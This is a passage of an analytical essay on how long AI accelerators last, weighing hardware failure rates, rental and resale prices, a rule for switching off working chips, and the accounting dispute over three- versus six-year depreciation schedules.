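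Researchers also trained the language model BLOOM at Jean Zay. The survey *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* (2024) reports that one or two GPUs failed each week in the 384-GPU cluster used for the training, or 14 to 27 a year per 100 GPUs. If every failure had been permanent, fewer than half of the GPUs would have lasted five and a half years at that rate. That would be hard to reconcile with the centre's normal practice, so many of the failures were probably temporary.

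The table converts the counts to yearly rates.

| Fleet or job | Event counted | Events a year per 100 chips |
|---|---|---|
| Delta, A100 | Critical errors | 1,350 |
| Summit, V100 | Failure records | 900 |
| Delta, H100 | Critical errors | 750 |
| BLOOM training | GPU failures | 14–27 |
| Llama 3 training, H100 | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 9 |
| Titan | Additional GPUs installed, including reworks | at least 9 |
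| Meta's 32,000-GPU job | Interruptions from GPUs and their memory | 3–5 |
| Delta, H100 | Permanent replacements | 0.8 |
| Delta, A100 | Permanent replacements | 0.4 |

### The claim that GPUs last one to three years

Some articles give a far shorter physical life. Sayers (2026), in *The Reason Why Data Center GPUs Have Such Short Lifespans*, writes that data-centre GPUs can last one to three years under heavy use and no more than five under lighter use. The heavy-use figure comes from an anonymous AI architect at Google, quoted in a post on X by an account called Tech Fund, and is not backed by a fleet size or a count of failures.

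An architect at Google could well have seen internal data, so the remark is worth checking against published evidence. If GPUs failed at ages spread evenly between one and three years, about 325 of Delta's 448 A100s would have failed during their almost two and a half years of regular service, but the centre replaced four. Delta's moderate utilisation could explain some of this gap, but Jean Zay runs its GPUs 85–94% of the time and still keeps them in intensive use for five to six years.

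The Llama 3 data support the same conclusion. If H100s failed permanently at a constant rate, with an average life of three years, about 800 of the 16,384 would have failed in 54 days. Each such failure during training would have stopped the job, but the job stopped unexpectedly only 419 times for all reasons combined. This test cannot rule out chips wearing out suddenly in their third year, but Jean Zay's practice makes that unlikely too.

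Sayers also cites a Google executive, Amin Vahdat, who said that the company's seven- and eight-year-old TPUs were still running at 100% utilisation. This shows that accelerators can work for that long. But TPUs are not GPUs, and the statement describes only the chips that survived, so it can't be used to calculate a failure rate.

The remark may have described how long companies keep GPUs before upgrading. Cao, Guo and colleagues (*DumpsterCluster*, 2026) put the typical time from shipment to decommissioning at around three years, in line with warranty periods, and note that data centres regularly retire GPUs that still work. They built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100s, GPUs released in 2018, and ran language models on it for a year. They first tested the GPUs and removed unsuitable ones, and they kept 10% extra in case of failures. Used chips may be less reliable, but these had clearly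 not all worn out after three years.

### Newer and hotter chips

All of this evidence comes from older chips, so it may not apply to newer ones. According to *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models* (2026), an H100 draws up to 700 watts, while Blackwell chips draw up to 1,000, or 1,200 in some liquid-cooled systems. According to the survey that reported BLOOM's failures, higher power consumption and rushed delivery may have contributed to high error rates in the A100 and H100. Heat also affected survival on Titan, where GPUs in the top section of the cabinets survived less well than those at the bottom.

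Higher power does not always mean higher temperatures, though. Delta's H100s averaged 37°C, slightly cooler than its A100s at 40°C, although they were also less busy. The H100s had more memory errors, but only three errors from the auxiliary processor and none on the links between GPUs. The researchers attribute the improvements to closer integration of the GPU with the server's main processor and to better driver software. Because of that integration, the result applies less directly to ordinary H100 servers, which use a different design.

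A Blackwell chip has 192 GB of memory. If each gigabyte had uncorrectable errors as often as on Delta's H100s, the chip would have one about every five years. Most of these errors would not end the chip's service life if its recovery mechanisms worked as well as the H100's.

Blackwell chips began shipping in volume only about two years ago, so nobody has seen how a large fleet of them behaves at five or six years old. This gap matters less for estimating the size of today's stock, because so little of the stock is old. A manufacturing fault that appeared in the first year or two would matter more, since a problem like Titan's in a single generation of chips could affect a large part of the world's capacity at once.

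### The effect on the stock

In steady growth, a constant loss rate δ lowers the stock by the fraction

δ / (g + δ)

For growth of 2.5-fold a year, g is about 0.92. A true loss of 9% a year would lower the stock by 0.09 / 1.01, or about 9%, and a loss of 1% would lower it by about 1%. The reduction is close to one year's losses because the average chip in such a stock is about a year old.

Growth would make up for the 9% reduction in about five weeks and for the 1% reduction in about four days. A physical loss of about 1% a year is a reasonable assumption for chips like those on Delta, and a 9% loss can be used to test how much a serious hardware fault could matter.

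Temporary downtime reduces working capacity by about as much. Delta's GPU servers were available 99.3–99.4% of the time, so repairs and resets reduced their capacity by 0.6–0.7%. The loss can be far larger when one job depends on every chip. Salpekar and colleagues estimate that conventional training on 100,000 GPUs would do useful work only 44% of the time, because each failure would stop the whole job for about ten minutes. Failures are less disruptive when running AI researchers, because each group of chips serves its own agents and a fault in one group need not stop the others.

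## When working chips are switched off

If only about 1% of accelerators physically fail each year, owners must retire most of them by choice. Many of these retired chips still work. Cao and colleagues built a cluster of 128 second-hand V100 GPUs, and only one failed in a year of continuous operation.

### The shutdown rule

A chip occupies a slot, meaning a place in a data centre with power, cooling and a network connection. The owner can decide whether to keep a working chip in its slot as follows:

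1. Estimate the value of an hour of the chip's work. For a cloud company, this is the rent. For a company that runs its own AI researchers, it is at least the rent the company could get from someone else.
2. Subtract the costs that would stop if the chip were off, which are electricity, cooling, upkeep and any space the owner could give up.
3. Subtract what a newer chip could earn in the same slot, after its own costs. If there are spare slots, this is zero, because the newer chip can go elsewhere.
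4. Keep the chip if anything is left.

In symbols, the owner keeps the chip while

v > c + o

where v is the value of the chip's hourly work, c is its avoidable running cost, and o is the net hourly value of the slot in its best alternative use.

The price an owner paid for a chip should not affect when they switch it off, because switching it off does not recover the money. An H100 bought for $34,000 in 2022 should be switched off at the same time as one bought second-hand for $18,500 in 2026. The price of the newer chip does matter, because the owner has not yet paid it. Rent on the building matters only if the owner can stop paying it, so a company locked into a ten-year lease saves no rent by leaving a slot empty.

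With spare slots, an H100 passes this test easily. Cao and colleagues' estimates of electricity cost per token imply that an H100 uses about 6 cents of electricity an hour at American prices. The chip draws up to 700 watts, so the electricity price is about 9 cents per kilowatt-hour. Suppose, for illustration, that cooling and the rest of the server roughly double the electricity bill to 13 cents an hour, and that space, staff and repairs add 40 cents, for a total running cost of 53 cents an hour. EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026) puts the H100's rent on 28 November 2026 at $2.95 an hour, which is $2.42 above the running cost.

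The rent would have to fall by 82%, or electricity alone would have to become about 20 times as expensive, before the owner did better by switching the chip off. Idle time matters more than either in practice, since a chip rented for half the hours in a month earns half as much, but even then an H100 would cover its costs.

### When every slot is full

In a full data centre, an owner can add a newer chip only by removing an old one. Ten H100s at 700 watts draw as much power as seven B200s at 1,000 watts, so an owner short of power could replace ten H100s with seven B200s. The running costs would be roughly the same, so the choice depends on the rents and the price of the new chips. Cao and colleagues put the price of a system with eight B200s at $600,000, or $75,000 per chip. Seven would together cost $525,000, which is $12 an hour over five years of constant use or $20 an hour over three.

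When an owner switches off a working chip depends on which rental prices the owner believes. The Korean news report *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) gives early-September prices of $3.28 an hour for an H100 and $6.75 for a B200, from Ornn, a trading platform for computing capacity. EconoTimes gives a much higher price for the B200 in late November, $9.52 an hour.

| Prices used | Ten H100s, rent per hour | Seven B200s, rent per hour | B200s less purchase cost over five years | B200s less purchase cost over three years |
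|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ornn, early September 2026 | $33 | $47 | $35 | $27 |
| EconoTimes, late November 2026 | $30 | $67 | $55 | $47 |

At the November prices, the owner should replace the H100s. At the September prices, replacing them makes a small gain if the B200s earn these rents for five years, but loses money if they earn them for only three. The H100s pass the spare-slot test in every case, so an owner who replaces them gives up chips that are still profitable.

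The table also assumes that today's rents will last, but longer contracts are priced as if rents will fall. Ornn's *The Economics of Open-Weight Inference* reports that in August 2026 the hourly price of a five-year contract was about 54% of the one-month price for the B200 and about 60% for the H100. These prices are analysts' estimates, not actual offers. If rents over the next five years averaged those fractions of the figures in the table, the ten H100s would make $20 an hour and the seven B200s $13 on the September prices. On the November prices, the H100s would make $18 and the B200s $24.

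Contracts for new chips also earn less per year the longer they run. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares what data-centre companies earn in a year from each megawatt of power. CoreWeave's contracts of three to six months bring in about $40 million, IREN's three-year contracts over $20 million, and a group of five-year contracts between $9.7 million and $18.7 million. An H100 rented at $2.95 an hour and using 1.4 kilowatts, including its share of the server and cooling, earns about $18 million per megawatt. New hardware therefore looks far better than old during a shortage lasting months, but an owner has to recover its price over years.

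Companies may also keep old chips because newer ones are sold out or need cooling that the building lacks. *The Second Contract* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that companies rarely dismantle or move an installed rack, and that the lowest rent they would accept depends on how it compares with leaving the rack switched off. The loan agreements of CoreWeave, IREN and Nscale also forbid them to sell GPU servers in the ordinary course of business.

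Owners who are free to sell their old chips have a further reason to replace them. Selling ten used H100s at $18,500 each would raise $185,000, or about $7 an hour over three years, which would be just enough to favor replacement in the September case. But buyers usually put the chips back into use, which leaves the world's stock unchanged even though the seller's falls by ten H100e. An estimate of one company's AI researchers therefore needs a higher retirement rate than an estimate for the whole world.

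### From frontier training to inference

Companies usually put an accelerator to several different uses before retiring it. They train the largest models on the newest chips. As better chips arrive, they move the older ones to smaller training runs and then to inference, which means running finished models, including those that work as AI researchers. Some chips are eventually sold second-hand.

An ageing chip can fall behind in training while it is still competitive at inference, because training is limited mainly by arithmetic and inference more often by memory bandwidth. *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025), from the Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, compares the H200 (a version of the H100 with more memory) with the B300, a top Blackwell chip. It finds that per dollar of purchase price, the H200 delivers 70% as much 8-bit arithmetic as the B300 but about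 the same memory bandwidth.

*What happens to old AI chips?* (Ma, 2025) cites analysts at the research firm Alpine Macro, who say that better software can make an A100 two to three times as fast as it was at first. They also argue that a larger number of older chips can often substitute for the latest hardware in inference.

An A100 can produce tokens more cheaply than newer chips. Ornn calculated the cost of renting chips to run gpt-oss-120b, an open model that uses only a small part of its parameters for each token. At full use, a million output tokens cost $0.12 on an A100, $0.27 on an H100 and $0.15 on a B200. The A100 and H100 measurements came from different serving setups, so the gap between them is uncertain. For an older model that uses all its parameters for every token, the A100 was the most expensive, at an estimated $0.28, compared with $0.26 for the H100 and $0.16 for the B200.

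The best measurement of the first stage is Epoch AI's study of the "frontier lifespan" of chip designs, the time from a design's public release to the publication of the last known frontier model trained on it. A frontier model is one that ranked among the ten largest by training compute when it came out. The study uses Epoch AI's databases of models and hardware, leaves out consumer graphics cards, and covers 149 frontier models trained on 14 chip designs.

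Epoch AI then excludes any design used for a frontier model in the previous seven months, since developers might use it again. In 95% of past cases, the next frontier model on a design came within seven months of the last. Five designs from the V100 onwards remain, with a median lifespan of 3.9 years and a range of 2.3 to 4.5. The seven older designs have a median of 2.6 years and a range of 0.6 to 3.7. Epoch AI puts more weight on the newer group because training became a large industrial activity in that period. On average, developers trained 9.3 frontier models on each newer design and 2.1 on each older one.

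Five designs are a small sample, and the method has biases in both directions. Developers publish a model weeks or months after they finish training it, which makes the lifespans slightly too long. Excluding designs still in use probably makes the median too short, because an unusually long-lived design stays out of the sample until developers stop using it. Epoch AI also could not identify the hardware used to train nine frontier models, and including them might change the result.

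Future chips may have shorter lifespans. IFP points out that Nvidia now releases a new generation about once a year, rather than every two or three years as it used to. But Hopper chips showed no sign of early retirement. In December 2025, more than three years after the H100's release, they were the main chips in 18 of the 20 most powerful publicly known GPU clusters.

The 3.9-year figure runs from when Nvidia or Google releases a design to when developers move their largest training runs to other chips, so it is not a service life. A chip bought two years after the release would have spent only 1.9 years at the frontier, and moving those runs elsewhere does not retire it. When Epoch AI repeated the calculation with a wider set of notable models, one design was still in use 6.5 years after release. The median in that wider set was lower, at 2.1 years, because it includes chips that few developers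 ever used.

### When cloud companies withdraw old chips

Cloud companies announce when they will stop renting out a type of machine, and this date is later than the end of its use in frontier training. According to Ornn's *On GPU Depreciation*, Microsoft scheduled the Azure cloud machines with K80, P100 and P40 GPUs, which Nvidia had launched between 2014 and 2016, for withdrawal in August and September 2023. It scheduled a series with V100s for withdrawal in September 2025, about seven and a half years after that chip's launch.

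Counting from launch overstates the service life of V100s that Microsoft bought later. For the shortest-lived chips, it would be better to count from the last purchase. Microsoft's purchase dates are not public, but the launch of the next generation of data-centre chips is a rough substitute for that date, since most buyers switch soon afterwards.

| Chip | Withdrawn from Azure | Years since its launch | Years since its successor's launch |
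|---|---|---|---|
| K80 | 2023 | about 9 | about 7 |
| P100 | 2023 | about 7 | 5 to 6 |
| V100 | 2025 | about 7.5 | about 5 |

If Microsoft bought most of its V100s before the A100 appeared in May 2020, those chips served for between five and seven and a half years. Any it bought later served for less time. Even five years is much longer than the three years from shipment to decommissioning that Cao and colleagues consider typical.

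Nvidia's software support lasted about as long, roughly eight or nine years from each chip's launch. Nvidia dropped the K80's generation from CUDA, its programming tools for GPUs, with version 12.0 in December 2022, and the P100's and V100's generations with version 13.0 in August 2025. Microsoft withdrew its P100s two years before Nvidia dropped them, so a lack of software cannot have been the reason for that withdrawal.

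Chips can keep working after either date. Older versions of CUDA still run on older chips, and Cao and colleagues wrote their own software to serve models on V100s. GPUTable's *Live Cloud GPU Prices* still listed V100s for rent in September 2026, a year after Microsoft's withdrawal date. A cloud service's withdrawal date is therefore good evidence of when one owner stopped using a chip, but it gives only a minimum for how long the chip worked.

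In August 2026, Tom's Hardware's *CoreWeave proves Nvidia's aging AI GPUs from 2020 can generate profit* reported that CoreWeave had signed a contract running into 2029 for A100s, nine years after the chip's launch. CoreWeave's own A100s will be younger than that, because the company bought them some time after the launch. The contract covers some A100s and doesn't show how many others CoreWeave has switched off.

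### What rental prices reveal

H100 rental prices fell for about two years and then recovered. The published figures are hard to combine into one series because some are for one-year contracts and others for hourly rentals, and some are advertised prices that perhaps few customers pay.

| Date | Type of price | H100 rent per hour |
|---|---|---|
| Peak | Market rate | over $8.00 |
| October 2025 | One-year contract | $1.70 |
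| 17 December 2025 | Silicon Data index | $2.10 |
| March 2026 | One-year contract | $2.35 |
| Early September 2026 | Ornn hourly rate | $3.28 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Completed rentals | $2.74 |
| Mid-October 2026 | Median advertised price | $3.53 |
| 28 November 2026 | Implied price | $2.95 |

The two October prices, both from EconoTimes, differ by 29% for the same chip in the same week, so comparisons within one series are safer. The Technology Express' *Nvidia H100 Prices Surge as AI Demand Outpaces Supply* reports that one-year contracts rose by nearly 40% between October 2025 and March 2026, when hourly capacity of every chip type was sold out. SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to soaring demand for Anthropic's models, growing use of open models, and new funding for AI companies. Ornn's hourly rate rose by another 22% in the month to early September, which 정 links to a shortage of newer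 chips.

Rental prices for much older chips did not recover. Sarı's *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* tracks posted prices from 75 providers. Between October 2024 and November 2026, the median for chips released from 2020 to 2023 rose from $1.35 to $1.60 an hour, while the median for the oldest group fell from $1.77 to $1.06. The listings behind each median change from month to month, so part of the price changes may come from providers joining or leaving.

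In late November 2026, the pressure shifted to the newest chips. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden oversupply. A Chinese summary of that reporting, 财联社's *英伟达芯片租赁价据悉暴跌高达40%，“大空头”伯里：恐怕还要跌* (2026), says multi-year rents for some of Nvidia's most advanced chips fell by 30–40% within weeks. It attributes the fall to new American export controls, which left more chips on the domestic market, and to higher borrowing costs and delays in building data centres, which reduced demand. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX had cut its prices for small Blackwell clusters, said prices for large training clusters were still rising.

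The evidence on B200s is mixed. Ornn's hourly rate for them fell by 8.8% between 8 and 24 November, but EconoTimes' implied price rose by 4.7% in the week to 28 November. The H100's implied price rose by 2.1% that week.

A fall in the rent for new chips does not necessarily hasten the retirement of old ones, because in a full data centre it lowers o, the value of the slot to a newer chip. Suppose the B200's late-November rent fell by 30% and the H100's stayed the same. After a three-year purchase charge, the seven B200s would earn $27 an hour instead of $47, so the owner would do better to keep the ten H100s, which together earn $30. The H100's rent would probably fall too, since customers can choose between the two chips, and a lower purchase price for B200s would favour replacement. But if the data centre had spare slots, the H100's rent would have to fall very far before the owner switched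 it off.

### Why a nearly worthless chip may still be running

Second-hand prices have fallen further than rents. Cao and colleagues collected eBay prices for two older GPUs. A V100 with 16 GB of memory cost $10,000 at launch and $60 in March 2026, a fall of 99.4%. An A100 with 40 GB went from $12,000 to $1,900, a fall of 84%.

They fitted the prices with the curve

P(t) = P₀ × e^(−(t/τ)^β)

where P₀ is the launch price, t is the age in months, τ sets the time scale, and β sets whether the decline speeds up. They estimate β at 2.43 for the V100 and 4.66 for the A100. Both are above one, so the chips lose value at an increasing rate as they age. The data start only when the chips were three or four years old, however, and the A100's curve gives odd results if extended. By March 2028, it would value the chip at about $10, at a time when CoreWeave's customer will still be renting A100s under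 contract.

A used chip's price reflects the profit a buyer expects from it after paying for everything else it needs, so the price can be close to zero while the chip still does useful work. Cao and colleagues estimate that a copy of their cluster would have cost about $22,000 in March 2026, of which the 128 GPUs accounted for only $7,680. Servers, networking and other parts made up the rest. A company with V100s already installed has those parts, so it can make sense for the company to keep running the chips even when nobody else will pay more than $60 for one.

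The A100 is a clearer case. The 80 GB version cost about $5,800 second-hand in March 2026, and A100s rented for about $1.35 an hour in December 2025. At that rate, six months of constant rental would bring in about as much as the chip cost. Nobody would pay that rent if A100s had no work to do. The low resale price is easier to explain by the cost and difficulty of finding a powered slot for the chip, and by doubt about how long rents will stay at this level.

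V100s are close to the point where owners following the rule would switch them off. Each is rated at up to 300 watts, so at 9 cents per kilowatt-hour, doubled as before to cover cooling and the server, it costs about 5.4 cents an hour to power. The cheapest V100 on GPUTable was listed at 5.3 cents an hour. The lowest listings can be misleading, and some on the same page look implausible, but an owner accepting that price would roughly break even on electricity.

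The V100s' earnings depend on the work they do. Cao and colleagues' cluster produced about 1,500 tokens a second running a 70-billion-parameter model. At the commercial price they give, $0.88 per million tokens, each GPU would earn 3.7 cents an hour, less than the 5.4 cents. Running an 8-billion-parameter model, at $0.10 per million tokens, the same cluster would earn about 6 cents per GPU an hour on ordinary conversations and about ten times that on tasks with long inputs.

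Cao and colleagues get a more favourable result for the large model because their electricity costs imply that each V100 draws only about 100 watts. Their figures also imply that electricity costs about a third as much in China as in the United States, so a V100 that loses money in one country could be worth running in the other. Owners therefore have a reason to move old chips to where electricity is cheaper before retiring them, and chips of the same generation will probably be retired at different ages in different countries.

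### Can the resale market absorb old chips?

In Princeton CITP's *AI Chip Lifespans*, Mihir Kshirsagar, who directs a technology policy clinic at the university, doubts that second-hand demand can keep pace with the supply of old chips. Nvidia had defended the cloud companies' five- and six-year depreciation schedules by saying that older chips find new uses in inference and scientific computing. Kshirsagar accepts that this could work in principle but argues that it needs three conditions and that none of them holds.

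Reselling chips requires enough buyers. Nvidia's data-centre revenue exceeded $115 billion a year when he wrote in December 2025, and he considers the market for used chips a small fraction of that. Most businesses rent AI services from the large cloud companies instead of running their own hardware. A buyer of used H100s also needs power, cooling and expertise, and the companies that have these are largely the ones that want to sell.

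New chips must also arrive slowly enough for buyers to absorb the old ones. Kshirsagar compares Nvidia's frequent releases with Tesla's price cuts on new cars, after which used Teslas lost 25–30% of their value a year. Even without price cuts, a better Nvidia chip at a similar price makes the old one worth less.

Finally, rents should show healthy demand for old chips. Kshirsagar notes that the H100's rent fell from over $8 an hour to about $2.10 and concludes that rents had dropped to little more than running costs. This is the weakest part of his case. At $2.10 an hour, electricity and cooling would take about 6% of the rent, and all running costs, at the illustrative 53 cents an hour, would take only a quarter. His conclusion could hold for an owner who also has to repay loans on the hardware, but that owner would still owe the money after switching off the chips.

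Events since then have mostly contradicted his forecast of weak demand. Ornn reports that between March and September 2026, the share of listed hourly-rental A100 capacity in use rose from 74% to 90%. Listed capacity also grew by 13%, so the amount on rent grew by about 37%. The rental price rose by 20% over the same period, which, combined with the rise in use, points to stronger demand. Ornn has a commercial interest in the trading of computing capacity, its figures do not cover chips that companies use themselves, and it does not claim to know what caused the increase. Similarly, CoreWeave's chief executive said that when a contract for a batch of H100s ended, the company immediately rented them out again at 95% of the original price.

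Kshirsagar expects old chips to find buyers, but at prices too low to justify the accounting schedules. Most of his argument is therefore about market value, and it could be right even if every H100 stayed in service.

He does make one argument about retirement, which is that the owner of a data centre short of power will compare revenue per kilowatt and remove the H100s once newer chips earn several times as much. This is the full-slot case of the shutdown rule, and the late-November prices support it. Kshirsagar adds an estimate that Blackwell chips are about 25 times as efficient, but that seems far too high for most work. IFP examined Nvidia's claim of a 30-fold advantage and found that it compared Blackwell at its best with Hopper at its worst. After allowing for price, IFP estimates that the two are about equal for many inference tasks and that Blackwell has up to a fivefold advantage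 for the tasks that suit it best. Cao and colleagues' results with the 8-billion-parameter model imply that a B200 needs about two-thirds as much electricity per token as an H100, even with newer software on the B200.

One counterargument is that old chips stay on when customers want more computation than the industry can supply. This holds if new chips are scarce, because owners have nothing better to put in the slots and high rents keep even A100s profitable. But if new chips are plentiful and powered slots are scarce, high demand makes each slot more valuable for a newer chip, which gives owners a reason to remove old chips that still make money. In September 2026, companies that could not get enough Blackwell chips were turning to H100s. By the end of November, Nvidia's customers had unsold servers and data-centre construction was running late. Kshirsagar's power argument would begin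 to apply under these conditions.

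## The dispute over three-year and six-year useful lives

Most of the public argument about how long accelerators last concerns company accounts. The largest technology companies write off their servers over five or six years. Critics say the chips inside are worth using for only two or three years, and that the companies therefore understate their expenses and overstate their profits. *GPU Depreciation Explained* (Sean, 2026) gives the example of $1 billion of servers, which would add $167 million to annual expenses on a six-year schedule and $333 million on a three-year one.

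The short and long figures can both be true of the same chip because they often measure different things. A figure of two or three years usually estimates how long a chip earns enough to justify its purchase price, or how long it remains competitive with the newest hardware. A figure of five or six years usually estimates how long the owner keeps it running.

### The companies' schedules

The table gives the accounting useful lives of servers at seven companies. The current figures for Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and CoreWeave come from Sean's summary of their latest annual reports. SiliconANGLE's *Resetting GPU depreciation* (2025) gives the figure for Nebius, a smaller AI cloud company, and the early changes at the three biggest cloud companies. For Oracle, Cooper's *Hyperscaler depreciation* (2026) gives only a range for the largest companies as a group.

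| Company | Accounting life of servers (years) | Changes since 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 6, or 5 for some | 3 to 4 (2020), 4 to 5 (2022), 5 to 6 (2024), 6 to 5 for some (2025) |
| Alphabet | Generally 6 | From 3 or 4 to 6 by 2023 |
| Microsoft | 2 to 6 | From 3 or 4 to 6 by 2023 |
| Meta | 5.5 for most | From a range of 4 to 5 to 5.5 for most (2025) |
| Oracle | 5 or 6 | Extended |
| CoreWeave | 6 | 5 to 6 (2023) |
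| Nebius | 4 (late 2025) | – |

Sean points out that none of the filings lists GPUs separately. They include accelerators under servers and network equipment, along with the ordinary machines that run websites and databases. International accounting standards require a company to depreciate each significant part of an asset over its own life, but American rules do not. Cooper thinks this may well make the early depreciation on AI infrastructure too low, though he does not consider the useful lives unreasonable.

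Amazon has explained its changes in the most detail, and Hudson Labs' *Amazon Server and Networking Equipment Useful Life Changes* collects the wording from its filings. In 2022, Amazon attributed the longer life to improvements in its hardware, software and data-centre designs. The change lowered that year's depreciation by $3.6 billion, and the 2024 extension lowered depreciation by another $3.2 billion. In January 2025, Amazon went back to five years for some of its servers and networking equipment, citing "the increased pace of technology development", particularly in AI. This added $1.4 billion to the year's depreciation.

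Meta lengthened its schedule on the same day. The only reason Meta (2025) gave was that it had completed an assessment of useful lives. According to Hudson Labs' *Meta's Server Useful Life Went 4 to 5 to 5.5 Years*, the change reduced depreciation in 2025 by $2.92 billion.

That is a surprisingly large saving for an extra half-year. Meta's servers and network assets had cost $68.4 billion by the end of 2024, and a five-year schedule would charge about $13.7 billion a year on them. Meta saved about 21% of that, more than the 9% expected from spreading the same cost over 5.5 years. This is partly because a company applies a new useful life only from the date of the change. A four-year-old server on a five-year schedule has a fifth of its cost left to write off in the coming year. Under the new schedule, Meta spreads that fifth over 18 months, so the coming year's charge falls by a third. Some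 of Meta's servers had also been on a four-year schedule.

The main revision in 2026 was to the useful lives of buildings. CFO Dive reports that from July, Microsoft is writing off data centres and offices over 25 years instead of 15, citing its operating history and the expected use of the buildings. PYMNTS's *Microsoft Extends Data Center Lifespans to Soften AI Buildout Costs* adds that the change affects how Microsoft classifies future leases. Sean found no change to server lives in Microsoft's report for the year ending June 2026.

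### The case for short lives

The best-known critic is Michael Burry, the investor whose bet against the American housing market was the subject of *The Big Short*. In November 2025, he called the extension of useful lives "one of the more common frauds of the modern era". According to National Law Review, he believes that companies replace this hardware every two to three years and that this cycle reflects its real economic life. He estimates that the largest cloud companies would report $176 billion more depreciation between 2026 and 2028 if they used these shorter lives.

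National Law Review replies that extending a useful life is not fraud in itself. The accounting rules treat it as a change of estimate, which a company must be able to support and an auditor can check. Cooper adds that a company planning to sell its servers after three years should deduct the expected resale price before calculating depreciation. Annual depreciation may therefore differ less between a three-year and a six-year schedule than the years alone suggest.

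Burry's figure is a problem for counting chips mainly because it conflates the replacement cycle, which is how long companies keep their chips, with economic life, which is how long the chips earn a good return. Microsoft kept most of its V100s for at least five years, which is evidence against a replacement cycle of two or three. Burry could still be right that chips stop earning a good return after two or three years, even if companies have retired none of them by then.

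The $176 billion is also a poor guide to how much service life matters. Under the straight-line method, yearly depreciation is the original cost of everything still on the schedule, divided by the length of the schedule. If spending has been growing at a steady continuous rate g, this comes to

D = I × (1 − e^(−gL)) / (gL)

where I is the current rate of spending and L is the accounting life. If spending on servers grows by 70% a year, like the largest cloud companies' capital spending, a three-year schedule gives yearly depreciation equal to 50% of current spending, and a six-year schedule gives 30%. Halving the accounting life therefore raises depreciation by 66%. Halving the actual service life of every accelerator would cut the installed stock by only about 6%, with chip output growing 2.5-fold a year.

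Slower growth would reduce the effect of useful life on depreciation but increase its effect on the stock of chips. If spending levelled off, the three-year and six-year schedules would eventually produce the same yearly depreciation, because the three-year schedule would charge twice as much per server on half as many servers. But if chip output levelled off, chips that lasted six years would give a stock twice as large as chips that lasted three. Because spending is currently growing quickly, the accounting dispute involves large sums, while service life has little effect on the number of AI researchers.

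Kshirsagar (2025), in *Lifespan of AI Chips*, gives an even shorter range of one to three years, which he attributes to both physical wear and obsolescence. His evidence for wear is an anonymous Google architect's estimate, which Sayers also cites. That estimate is hard to reconcile with the low replacement rate on Delta.

His argument from obsolescence is stronger. He writes that Nvidia's Blackwell-based GB200 runs models four to five times as fast as an H100, so a company whose competitors have GB200s may find its three-year-old chips "economically obsolete even if they still function". But those chips may still pass the shutdown rule and keep running.

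Kshirsagar focuses mainly on competition. In his example, Microsoft spends about $40 billion a year on computing hardware. One year's purchases add about $13 billion to annual expenses if they are depreciated over three years, and about $6.5 billion if they are depreciated over six. He argues that the difference lets Microsoft offer AI services at prices that new competitors cannot match. The gap reverses in years four to six, when the expense is still about $6.5 billion a year under the six-year schedule but zero under the three-year one. He accepts that the advantage is temporary but thinks it lasts long enough for companies to lock in their customers.

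Chris Brightman, a partner at the investment firm Research Affiliates, puts the economic life of AI hardware at about three years. *The hidden menace behind Big Tech's AI arms race* (Tully, 2026) reports Brightman's results for the H100. The chip made a profit of $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%. In its fourth year it lost more than $4,400, a return of minus 34%, and the results got worse after that.

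Brightman's definition of economic life explains much of the dispute. He considers a chip obsolete when its revenue no longer covers its running costs, its yearly depreciation and the cost of the capital invested in it. The shutdown rule leaves out depreciation. Brightman agrees that the hardware can physically run for much longer.

If Brightman's percentages are returns on the H100's remaining book value, that value was about $26,300 in the second year and $12,900 in the fourth, so depreciation was about $6,700 a year. Without depreciation, the fourth-year loss of $4,400 becomes a surplus of about $2,300, and leaving out the cost of capital as well would make the surplus larger. By this rough calculation, the owner should keep the chip running despite the loss, unless the owner needs its slot for a newer chip.

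Rents were also too high for such a loss in late 2026, when the oldest H100s were about four years old. A fully rented H100 at $2.95 an hour makes about $21,000 a year after subtracting the illustrative running cost of 53 cents an hour used earlier. Subtracting $6,700 of depreciation leaves more than $14,000, before accounting for idle time and the cost of capital.

Brightman also claims, according to Tully, that only about a third of the big companies' spending pays for expansion, while most of the rest replaces what they already have. Taken literally, this claim would matter more for the stock. He uses an estimate that AI capital spending grew from $250 billion in 2024 to $650 billion in 2026, or about 61% a year. At that rate, a company that replaced all its hardware after three years would be replacing purchases equal to 24% of its current spending. With output of computing capacity growing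 2.5-fold a year, the retired chips would have only about 6% of the capacity of the new ones. Brightman's two-thirds must therefore include the cost of keeping up with competitors, and using it for R would make retirements about ten times too large.

Some critics rely on resale prices. In AFP's *AI's $400 bn problem* (2025), Gil Luria of the financial firm D.A. Davidson says that chips lose 85–90% of their market value within three to four years. That was too pessimistic for the H100, which sold second-hand for about $18,500 in 2026, about 46% below its 2022 price. Even if prices had fallen as far as he said, the buyers would mostly have put the chips back into use.

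### The case for long lives

Nvidia responded to Burry in November 2025 that its customers depreciate chips over four to six years, based on how long they have seen chips last and how heavily they use them. This is a claim about service life, so it bears directly on the stock of working chips. But the observations must come largely from older chips, since no H100 will have been in service for six years until 2028. Nvidia also has an interest in longer estimates, because customers can more easily justify buying chips that they expect to use for longer.

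AFP contrasts Nvidia's statement with remarks by the company's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in March 2025. He said that once Blackwell was available, nobody wanted the previous generation, and that there were "not many" circumstances in which Hopper was fine. The two positions are less contradictory than they look, because a company may have no interest in buying another H100 when it can get a B200 but still have good reason to keep the H100s it has.

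Amazon also defends its schedule. According to Tully, its chief executive, Andy Jassy, told shareholders that the company's chips, servers and networking equipment have useful lives of five to six years. Amazon has much better data on its own machines than outside critics do, but Jassy's figure covers ordinary servers as well as accelerators.

CoreWeave's main evidence is that its customers keep renting old chips. It rented out H100s again at 95% of the original price, and it has an A100 contract that runs into 2029. These deals show that chips can earn well above their running costs midway through their lives, not just that they still work. They do not show what share of a cohort is still in service, because CoreWeave has an obvious reason to mention the contracts that went well. CoreWeave also adopted its six-year schedule in January 2023, when H100s were almost new, so it cannot have based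 that decision on its later experience with them.

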